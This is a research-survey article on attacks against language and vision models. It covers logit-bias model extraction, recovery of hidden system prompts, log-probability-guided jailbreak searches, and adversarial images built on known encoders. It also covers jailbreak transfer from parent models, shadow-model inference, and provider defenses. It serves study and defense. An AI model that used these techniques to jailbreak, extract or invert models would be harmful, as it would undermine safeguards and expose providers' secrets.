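The same setup can produce a defense. Xu and colleagues kept one copy of the classifier fixed as the target and trained a second copy on both original and altered reviews, always with the original labels. They alternated one attacking step with two defending steps. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) calls this general approach adversarial training and reports that most work on defending language systems uses it.

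For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained two more classifiers, one on HotFlip's examples and one on TextFooler's, and then attacked all the classifiers. The generator in this test had no copy mechanism, because the defense worked better without it.

| Classifier | No attack | TYC | HotFlip | TextFooler | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Trained on HotFlip | 96.6% | 69.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
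| Trained on TextFooler | 96.9% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Trained with the generator | 97.2% | 76.0% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

The classifier trained with the generator had the highest accuracy in every column, but its protection was uneven. HotFlip became almost harmless, while TextFooler still cut accuracy to 76.5%, only 2.9 percentage points higher than the original classifier's accuracy under the same attack. Training on HotFlip's examples made the classifier weaker against three of the four attacks, including HotFlip itself. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of those examples. Label preservation therefore also matters for training, because a review whose sentiment has changed but which carries the old label trains the classifier on a wrong answer.

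Xu and colleagues do not say whether they retuned the attacks for each new classifier. If they kept the old settings, an attacker who adapted to the defense might do better than the attacks in the table.

### Trained attackers for large language models

These older results come from attacks on small classifiers with two possible answers. BERT, the strongest model in the study, was never attacked directly. But the idea of training an attacker once and then reusing it has since spread to large language models. The attacker is now usually a language model that learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need the victim's gradients. Developers use such models for red teaming, or attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes one that can pursue goals it wasn't trained on.

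Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses a trained attacker to find flaws in its browser agent.

The nearest modern parallel to the 2021 setup is GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained alongside a group of defending models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's plain-language account, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Unlike Xu and colleagues' generator, it queries its target while preparing an attack.

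GPT-5.6 was much harder to attack. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attempts in similar scenarios succeeded. As in 2021, the protection varied with the test. On attacks and types of task the developers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attempts, and 89% in the best case.

The newest results show far better transfer than the 2021 generator achieved. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model without using any victim's weights or output scores. They report that, with ten tries per test case and no further training, it succeeded in 22% to 95% of cases on six language models it had never trained against.

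## What can an attacker learn from output probabilities?

Yin and colleagues trained their attacker model without any victim's output scores. When a provider returns scores, an attacker can learn things that the text of an answer doesn't reveal. Researchers have used scores to measure the size of a hidden layer in commercial models, to copy the last layer of two such models, and to reconstruct prompts that an operator meant to hide. Scores also help an attacker search for harmful answers by showing whether a failed attempt came close.

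### What an interface can expose

An interface may return only the text of one answer. Suppose two prompts both lead a model to answer "yes", with a probability of 0.99 after the first and 0.55 after the second. An attacker who sees only text gets the same answer both times. The attacker could roughly estimate the probabilities by sending each prompt many times and counting the answers, but a token with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear.

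Some interfaces also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, often the top 5 or 20. A complete list of logits would reveal more, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no commercial model whose interface provided one.

The probabilities of unlikely tokens are useful to an attacker because they contain information about the earlier text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 Wikipedia passages and replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym. Far beyond the replaced word, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens had barely changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

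An attacker can often obtain these hidden values through logit bias, a setting that adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the model picks one. Developers use it to block unwanted words or keep answers in a fixed format. In early 2024, OpenAI's version covered up to 300 tokens per request and accepted values from −100 to 100.

Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5 and the attacker wants to measure a token whose logit is −9. The attacker adds 20 to the second token's logit, which lifts it to 11 and puts the token at the top of the visible list. The two reported log-probabilities now differ by 6. Subtracting 6 from 20 gives the original gap of 14. With five visible log-probabilities, one token serves as the reference and each query measures four others.

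The attacker can find the same gap from text alone if the model always picks its most likely token. They raise the bias step by step until the model picks the second token, which happens at just over 14. This takes more queries. Of the versions Carlini and colleagues tested, the best one with five log-probabilities needed a quarter of a query per token and agreed with the true logits to 23 bits. The best one without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per token and agreed to 18 bits.

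### Counting hidden dimensions

A language model's last layer starts from a fairly short list of numbers, the hidden vector, and produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. It does so by multiplying the hidden vector by a tall matrix with one row per token:

logits = matrix × hidden vector

The length of the hidden vector is the model's width. The smallest of the original LLaMA models has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits. This limits which lists of logits the model can produce, and an attacker can measure this limit.

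An example model has four output words and a width of two. Its hidden vectors for prompts A, B and C are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, −3).

| Word | Row of the matrix | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| later | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 11 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of logits. Column B is not a multiple of column A, so the width is at least two. The attacker then finds that 3 × A − 2 × B gives C's first two logits, since 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 and 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3. The same mixture also gives C's other two logits, 1 and 11, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the hidden vector had a third number. The logits for every further prompt are also a mixture of A and B, so the width is two.

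On a real model, the attacker collects outputs for slightly more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions, then computes the singular values of the collection, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. Singular values beyond the number of hidden dimensions should be zero, but rounding makes them tiny instead, so the attacker finds that number by looking for a sharp drop. The outputs need to cover only somewhat more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, not the whole vocabulary.

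Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models whose widths they could check. For five of them, the estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 dimensions instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of them.

The collected outputs also contain a scrambled copy of the last layer. In the table, each entry in column A is twice the first number in that row of the matrix plus the second number, and column B is a different mixture of the same two numbers. The attacker can't fully recover the original matrix from these columns, because a model with a scrambled matrix and hidden vectors scrambled in the opposite way would produce exactly the same logits.

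### What this revealed about commercial models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of the company's models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
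| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers copied the last layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and saw a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. The guess is plausible but not certain, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

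Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model used around 7 billion parameters, because most known models of that width do. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters at a time.

A model's width and last layer are a small part of it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue to the layer below, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. The result matters more for how researchers classify attackers. Someone who starts with only output scores can work out part of the architecture for a few hundred dollars, so access to scores and knowledge of the architecture aren't fully separate kinds of partial knowledge.

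Honest users can benefit from the same method. The set of outputs that a model can produce works as a signature, which changes when the developer retrains the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues used this signature to tell apart neighboring training checkpoints of one small open model. Customers could use it to detect an unannounced update, or to catch a company that sells someone else's open model as its own.

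After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) report in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that logit bias no longer affects the log-probabilities OpenAI returns. An attacker who adds 20 to a token's logit can therefore no longer see the effect in those log-probabilities.

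### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Operators often keep their system prompts secret. Morris and colleagues were the first to reconstruct hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. They ran Llama 2 7B on 2.33 million prompts and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of each answer. They then trained a much smaller model, called an inverter, to predict the prompt from those probabilities.

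The inverter recovered 27% of held-out prompts word for word, and 23% when trained on the chat version of Llama 2. Another inverter, trained on the chat model's text, recovered none exactly. Many of the failures were close. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize came back as a question about *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) raised the rate by reading the probabilities for many tokens of the answer instead of only the first. This helps because some information about the prompt appears only later in the answer. In one example, the inverter assigned a high probability to "afraid" being in the prompt once the model had produced "fear".

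Reading the full list of probabilities at every step would be too expensive, but an attacker doesn't need all of them. A model computes its logits linearly from its hidden state, so about as many log-probabilities as the model has hidden dimensions are enough to recover the rest. The same property makes model extraction possible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needs an estimated 4,600 log-probabilities per step instead of 100,277.

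The success rate depended heavily on the kind of prompt. The text-only method in this table is an inverter that another team trained on generated text.

| Prompts given to Llama 2 Chat | Recovered exactly from probabilities | Recovered exactly from text only |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 51% | 21% |
| Requests for code | 60% | 17% |
| Conversations about helpful and harmful behavior | 13% | 1% |

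The secret system prompts of commercial products are harder to recover. On two collections of system prompts, Nazir and colleagues' reconstructions had BLEU scores of only 8 and 11 out of 100, compared with 79 for ordinary prompts like those in training. Training the inverter further on 50 examples from each collection helped, but the results were still far from exact. The researchers think the scores were low probably because developers train models not to reveal system prompts. Newer models may also be harder to attack, since the inverter recovered only 33% of ordinary prompts from Llama 3 Instruct.

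An inverter also works poorly on models other than the one it was trained for. When Nazir and colleagues used their Llama 2 inverter on Mistral 7B, it scored 38 out of 100 for word overlap between the true and recovered prompts, while the text-only inverter scored 61. To get the full benefit of probabilities, an attacker would have to collect a large training set from each new target model, which is easy with an open model and expensive through a commercial interface.

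### Guiding a search for harmful answers

A model may refuse a harmful request in the same words whether or not it came close to answering. Log-probabilities can show the difference, so an automated search can use them as a score.

LAA, which researchers have labeled gray-box, black-box and white-box, combines such a search with a handwritten prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also reported results for the handwritten prompt alone, which show how much the search added.

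| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |

Log-probabilities made no difference on the weakest model but were decisive on two others. The search in the last column usually started from a result that had worked on an easier request. This mattered a great deal for Llama-2-Chat-7B, where a search from scratch reached only 50%. Differences like this may explain the 2% that Park and colleagues measured for LAA on the same model.

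Withholding log-probabilities did not reliably protect Anthropic's Claude models. Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run their search on these models, so they reused results from GPT-4. These results succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests for four Claude models and on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. They then reached 100% on all six models through a feature of Anthropic's interface unrelated to probabilities, although the judge wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's answers as successes.

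Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use log-probabilities differently in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*. Safety training rewards a model for safe answers, and the researchers infer an approximation of that reward from the answers of an open Llama model. They then reverse the inferred reward and use it to choose among the victim's most likely tokens as the victim generates its answer. They also apply it to other models without retraining it.

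For commercial models, the researchers used only the log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returned. They compared their attack with GCG on two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Requests | GCG | Reward stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 52.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HarmBench | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 8.5% | 15.5% |

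The comparison doesn't isolate the value of log-probabilities. GCG needs gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide, so it could only have attacked these models with strings developed on other models. Qian and colleagues also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which inflates the success rates. When a GPT model rated how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5, reward stealing averaged only 1.21 on GPT-4o for the AdvBench requests.

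Neither paper gives a success rate for a current commercial model. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked OpenAI models dating from November 2023 to May 2024. Qian and colleagues' paper is newer, but the two commercial models they attacked date from the same period.

### What providers can withhold

Removing logit bias is the most direct defense against model extraction. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full list of probabilities without logit bias. Honest developers would lose a way to control format and vocabulary, although Carlini and colleagues note that a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of the benefit. They also warn that other settings, such as temperature, might leak the same information over a longer series of queries. Removing logit bias does nothing against LAA, which needs only the log-probability of one of the most probable tokens.

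Returning fewer log-probabilities gives limited protection if users can still set logit bias. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a full output takes 25,000 queries with five log-probabilities and 800,000 with none. They suspect that OpenAI was relying on the larger number of queries for protection. But once someone has collected enough outputs to know a model's signature, each new output takes only about 800 queries with five log-probabilities. An attacker could also publish the signature for others to use.

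If attackers can't use logit bias, giving them only a short list of probabilities protects prompts against inverters that rely on those probabilities. Morris and colleagues found that reconstruction was poor until the inverter had almost the entire distribution. Short lists are less effective against a search for harmful answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues had only the top 20 log-probabilities for GPT-4 Turbo and found that this was rarely a problem. On two open models, Qian and colleagues' attack kept working as the lists of candidate tokens were shortened, until they were so short that the model's writing lost its variety.

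Shorter lists most hurt users who need to know how confident a model is. For example, a developer who complained in Google's forum about losing log-probabilities was using Gemini as a classifier. A classifier that returns only a label can't separate clear cases from those a person should check. Outside auditors would also lose the signature test.

Rounding the log-probabilities would harm these users less, since a rough level of confidence is often enough, though it would be worse for someone comparing two nearly equal options. It probably offers limited protection while logit bias remains available. Text-only attacks use just the winning token, which is much coarser than any rounded number, and Carlini and colleagues still recovered logits to 18 bits this way.

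Random noise has a similar effect, and OpenAI's models already have some. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with every setting fixed, the log-probabilities varied. This made their search less efficient, but it still reached a 96% success rate. For extraction, Finlayson and colleagues treated the variation as a random choice among a few fixed outputs, which raised their estimate from 25,000 queries per output to 133,000. Carlini and colleagues say that more noise could prevent extraction but might make the model less useful.

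Rate limits work better against some attacks than others. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 Turbo model took up to 40 million queries, which a provider could notice or forbid. LAA makes at most 10,000 changes in each run of its search, and reconstructing a single prompt takes only a few thousand log-probabilities per step once the attacker has an inverter. A limit low enough to stop these attacks would also affect ordinary developers. In the Google forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, one user reported reaching the daily maximum after three calls and called the feature unusable.

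Carlini and colleagues considered a narrower limit, on the number of biased queries about any one prompt. The provider would have to set this limit without regard to the model's true width, or else the limit would reveal the width. It would also have to record everyone's queries and combine the records across accounts to catch an attacker who uses several. Keeping these records would create a privacy risk for other users.

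A provider can also change the model instead of the interface. Carlini and colleagues added artificial dimensions to GPT-2 Small so that an attacker would measure a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The change had little effect on the model's predictions. This defense hides the width without taking anything away from users, but it doesn't protect prompts or prevent harmful answers.

Even an interface that returns only text leaks information about the prompt. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the only foolproof protection was to withhold probabilities and always return the most likely token. That claim now seems too confident, given the 21% that a text-only inverter later recovered from Llama 2 Chat. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who has a single answer to a user's prompt, and another who collects many answers from a service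 with a secret system prompt. *PTP* (2026) trains an inverter to write backward from the answer, one token at a time. It counts any prompt that could have produced the answer as a success, which is a looser standard than exact recovery.

### What the main providers expose in 2026

Commercial interfaces now reveal less than they did when researchers ran most of these attacks. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message developers can expect from the GPT-5 series, saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

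Access to log-probabilities varies across Google's models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro stopped returning them through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Another user in the thread lost them on Gemini 2.5 too. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, forum user J_Kvt still received them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. According to the documentation of Pydantic, a software library for building AI applications, log-probabilities are available only through Vertex AI and only when the answer arrives all at once. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer points out that the settings for Google's newer Interactions interface appear to leave them out.

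These reports don't show that security was the reason. J_Kvt asked Google whether the change was a bug or deliberate. Anthropic was already withholding log-probabilities for Claude in 2024. None of these restrictions affects open models.

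## What can an attacker do who knows a model's parts or training but not its weights?

Even when a provider returns only text, an attacker may know partly how the developer built the model. Developers often start from public image encoders, public language models or published designs, and an attacker can study the same material offline. How much this helps depends on how closely the public material matches the victim model.

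### A known image encoder

A model that takes in pictures usually has a vision encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a connector that converts those vectors into a form the language model can read, and a language model that writes the answer. Many developers reuse a public encoder. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 models that researchers often attack. Four of them use the same version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and five use the same version of a similar encoder, EVA-CLIP.

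An attacker who downloads the encoder has its weights and gradients, so the usual methods for attacking images work on it directly. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what they call a gray-box attack. Their attacker has the victim's encoder but not its connector or language model, and doesn't know what the user will ask about the picture. The attacker runs PGD on the picture to turn the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original directions.

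It matters which vectors the attacker chooses. CLIP produces one vector for each small patch of the picture, plus a summary vector for the whole. The language model usually reads only the patch vectors. On the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, attacking the summary vector cut the caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors cut it to 7.1. (The score, CIDEr, measures how closely a model's captions match captions that people wrote.)

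Mei and colleagues also prove that some connectors can't cancel the change. Suppose the connector is a single linear layer, and σ is the smallest factor by which it stretches or shrinks any vector. Then

change in the language model's input ≥ σ × change in the encoder's output

If σ is 0.5 and the encoder's output changes by 10, the language model's input changes by at least 5. But this guarantee doesn't cover the models in the experiments. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, LLaVA-1.5 uses a small neural network as its connector, and OpenFlamingo uses a different mechanism. A changed input also may not produce a wrong answer, so the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

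Across OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, the attack cut the average caption score from 104.8 to 5.8 while changing no pixel by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 33.3% to 8.1%. It fell proportionally less on more general questions, from 66.2% to 36.3%. The language model attended more to the user's words when answering a question than when writing a caption, which may be why the altered pictures harmed answers less than captions.

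The next table compares this attack with two white-box attacks on the smaller LLaVA-1.5. The times are for the full caption test, and the white-box times are estimates.

| Attack | Access | Caption score | Accuracy on text in pictures | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 37.1% | 1.3 |
| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 | 8.1% | 25.5 |
| Ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 | 0.0% | 41.9 |
| VEAttack | Encoder only | 7.1 | 10.1% | 8.5 |

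The attacker with only the encoder beat one of the two white-box attackers on captions and took about a fifth as long as the other. White-box access helped more with questions, where the attacker could target the specific answer. An image altered using the encoder works for any question, so the attacker only has to make it once.

The attack was much weaker on models with other encoders. Mei and colleagues tried images tuned on CLIP against two such models, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, and allowed four times as much change to each pixel. Qwen-VL's caption score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2, and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 124.9. Images tuned on FARE, a version of CLIP hardened by training on adversarial images, cut the scores to 101.4 and 88.0. The researchers argue that fooling a hardened encoder takes deeper changes to what the picture seems to show, and that these changes carry over to other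 encoders.

Images tuned on ordinary CLIP lowered the score of a LLaVA-1.5 with the hardened encoder only from 102.4 to 100.4, but images tuned on the hardened encoder itself lowered it to 48.6. Switching to a hardened encoder therefore makes a model safer, but less so if the attacker knows about the switch.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, say that most attacks of this kind rest on a "strong assumption" that the attacker's encoder is the same as the victim's or very similar. Their attack succeeded on 55.4% of pictures against LLaVA, which uses the CLIP encoder they attacked, but only 39.0% against Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% against InternVL3. One reason is that encoders rely on different parts of a picture. The researchers marked the most important fifth of the patches for CLIP and did the same for another encoder, SigLIP. Of all the patches marked for either encoder,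 only about 16% were marked for both. Their attack therefore concentrates its changes on the parts of the picture that a caption mentions, since any model has to use those parts to describe it.

### Commercial models with unknown encoders

An attacker who doesn't know a commercial model's encoder can tune an image to fool several public encoders and hope that it also fools the commercial model. Dong, Chen and colleagues tried this on the Bard chatbot in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023).

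Newer attacks do much better than theirs on current models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, uses four public CLIP encoders as surrogates and moves the altered picture's embedding toward the chosen picture's, much as SGADV does with faces.

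M-Attack-V2 improves on M-Attack, which compared a random crop of one picture with a random crop of the other at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlapped heavily. These encoders cut a picture into patches on a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten crops before each step, which cancels much of this noise. It also aims at two extra pictures similar to the chosen one, so that the target varies less from step to step.

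| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method from the Bard study | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

The last row suggests that a wider range of surrogates can partly make up for not knowing the victim's encoder. The test used 100 pairs of pictures, and GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the victims. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. With a limit of 4, every attack of this kind was weak against the two GPT models.

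M-Attack-V2 fooled an older model, OpenAI's o3, 98% of the time, even though o3 reasons about the picture. In some cases o3's output mentioned suspicious marks in the picture and then still described the attacker's chosen content.

The method from the Bard study looks much stronger in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where it succeeded on 53.3% of pictures against GPT-5.4. Their own attack succeeded on 81.7%. They counted any wrong description as a success, which is easier to achieve than a particular wrong description. This probably explains most of why the method looks stronger in their tests, although the models attacked and the settings also differed.

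Both of these 2026 papers call their attacks black-box, while Mei and colleagues call theirs gray-box. The same altered image could be part of a gray-box attack on LLaVA and a black-box attack on GPT-6 Astra, because the attacker knows that the encoder matches LLaVA's but has no such knowledge about GPT-6 Astra's. This may be partly why *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* counts only four gray-box works and 36 black-box ones among 65.

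### A known parent or relative

Text attacks can transfer too, if the attacker has a surrogate, a language model that resembles the victim. Li and colleagues built such an attack and tested it on prompt injections that the attacker types in directly. They ran 20,000 handwritten combinations through the surrogate and recorded its internal activations and whether each attempt worked. They then trained a small network on these records to score new prompts. The attack replaces words at random and tends to keep the replacements that improve the score.

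They compared the resulting prompts with the handwritten ones they started from, and with prompts that GCG had optimized on Qwen2.5.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten starting prompts | 58.0% | 60.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 23.2% |
| GCG, built on Qwen2.5 | 58.7% | 20.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Activation-guided, built on Qwen2.5 | 71.6% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
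| Activation-guided, built on Llama 3.1 | 73.2% | 66.0% | 36.8% | 39.1% | 21.6% |

GCG's success rate falls as the victim becomes less similar to the surrogate. It drops by about two-thirds on Qwen2, an earlier model from the surrogate's developer, and almost to zero on the others. The activation-guided prompts don't follow this pattern, since those built on Llama 3.1 worked better on both Qwen models than on Llama 3.1 itself. The handwritten prompts did too, so the Qwen models were probably easier to attack. Most of the transfer also came from the handwritten prompts, as optimizing them on Qwen2.5 only raised the average success rate from 44.6% to 49.6% and made no difference on GPT-4o-mini.

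Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured the effect of ancestry more directly. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five datasets of general instructions, code or math, which gave them 40 victim models. Their attacker has full access to the parent model and knows that the victim descends from it, but doesn't know the fine-tuning data or settings and can't query the victim, which the researchers call "no-box" access.

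Jailbreak prompts that GCG built on the parent model succeeded on an average of 21.9% of requests against the fine-tuned victims, compared with 49.8% when GCG had full access to each victim. An attacker who knew only the parent therefore kept a little under half of the attack's success. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Tan and colleagues counted a transferred prompt only if it had also worked on the parent.

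The attack works best when the attacker has the victim's own parent model. In one test, the researchers built prompts on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna 7B together. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so this attacker had the parent and another model fine-tuned from it. The prompts succeeded on 40.2% of requests against victims descended from Llama-2-7B, but on only 0.6% against victims descended from Llama-2-13B, which has the same developer but doesn't share weights with Llama-2-7B. On victims from the other six parents, success ranged from 1.4% to 21.8%.

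Tan and colleagues then designed an attack that makes more use of the parent model. It learns to predict, from the parent's activations, which prompts will still work after fine-tuning, and it searches for prompts with a high predicted chance. Its success rate ranged from 62.6% to 89.0% across the eight families, higher than GCG achieved with full access in any of them. The two attacks search in different ways, so this doesn't show that access to the parent is better than access to the victim. AutoDAN with full access beat the new attack in four families. The new attack also used four other models fine-tuned from the same parent, which a real attacker would have to make.

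The choice of parent model mattered less with this stronger attack. Prompts built on the wrong parent often still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Training the victims on human preferences after fine-tuning lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

Models can also be related through their training data. *ThinkTrap* (2025) presents prompts that make a model write extremely long answers, which ties up the provider's computers. Prompts built on a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, transferred well to Qwen models trained on the same outputs, but transfer within a single model family was limited. The models probably learned to produce long chains of reasoning from the shared data, so the data mattered more than the original model. An attacker therefore needs to know where a weakness came from to choose a suitable surrogate.

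### A known training procedure

An attacker who knows how a developer trained a model can train imitations of it, called shadow models. The attacker can't see the original model's training data, but knows what went into each shadow model and can look for differences in what the shadow models write. Huang and colleagues used shadow models to estimate the share of women among the patients in a private set of medical conversations.

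The attacker samples datasets from their own conversations with seven different proportions of women, from 20% to 80%. For each proportion, they fine-tune five or six models with the same starting model, method, template and dataset size as the victim. Each of these 35 to 42 models generates many texts from a few general openings, and the attacker counts how often each word appears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "her" appears in 18% of texts from shadow models whose training data was 50% women, and in 24% of texts from those whose data was 70% women. If "her" appears in 21% of the victim's texts, the best estimate is that the victim's training data was 60% women. The real attack uses the words whose frequency follows the share of women most closely, such as "his", "her" and "ovaries", and trains a small model to estimate that share from their frequencies. It worked best with 30 to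 35 words.

The simpler black-box attack requires no shadow models and no knowledge of the training procedure. The attacker samples a few thousand texts from the victim model, uses GPT-4o to label the patient's gender in each one, and reports the share of women.

The researchers tested both attacks on victim models trained on data with 30%, 50% or 70% women. Some models had learned to produce only the doctor's answer, and others the whole conversation. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

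| Starting model | Answers only, black-box | Answers only, gray-box | Whole conversation, black-box | Whole conversation, gray-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

An attacker who guessed 50% every time would have an average error of 13.3 points. When the victim had learned only the answers, the black-box attack did worse than this guess on all three models, and the gray-box attack did clearly better than the guess on two. When the victim had learned whole conversations, both attacks were accurate, and the black-box attack was slightly better, though it requires much less knowledge and work.

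The difference arises because a patient's gender usually appears in the patient's question, and a victim trained only on answers doesn't learn to write such questions. When it has to generate one, it produces what its starting model would have written. Llama 1 wrote about women 64.2% of the time before any fine-tuning, so the black-box attack's error on Llama 1 was 1.5 points when the true share of women was 70%, but 36.5 points when it was 30%. Shadow models built from the same starting model share this bias, which lets the attacker correct for it.

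This is why the attacker needs to know the starting model. Huang and colleagues repeated the gray-box attack on a Llama 1 victim with shadow models built from Llama 3. When the true share was 30% or 70%, the error for victims trained only on answers rose from about 7 points to about 20, which is no better than guessing 50%. For victims trained on whole conversations, the wrong starting model made little difference.

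The gray-box attacker has no access to the victim's weights or private records, but needs many texts and a closely matched second dataset. Measuring rare words took about 100,000 texts for each of three openings, while 500 texts were enough to bring the black-box error below 2 points on a Llama 3 trained on whole conversations. The researchers didn't try the gray-box attack on the share of patients with certain medical conditions, because they found it hard to build a matched dataset for several properties at once.

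The black-box attack worked fairly well on those conditions without one. On the Llama 3 trained on whole conversations, its error was 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders, which made up 5.1% of the data, and 1.8 points for digestive disorders, which made up 12.7%. It was less accurate for childbirth, which made up 10.6%, with an error of 4.6 points. Both the patient and the doctor usually mention the condition, so a model trained only on answers also revealed a good deal about mental and digestive disorders.

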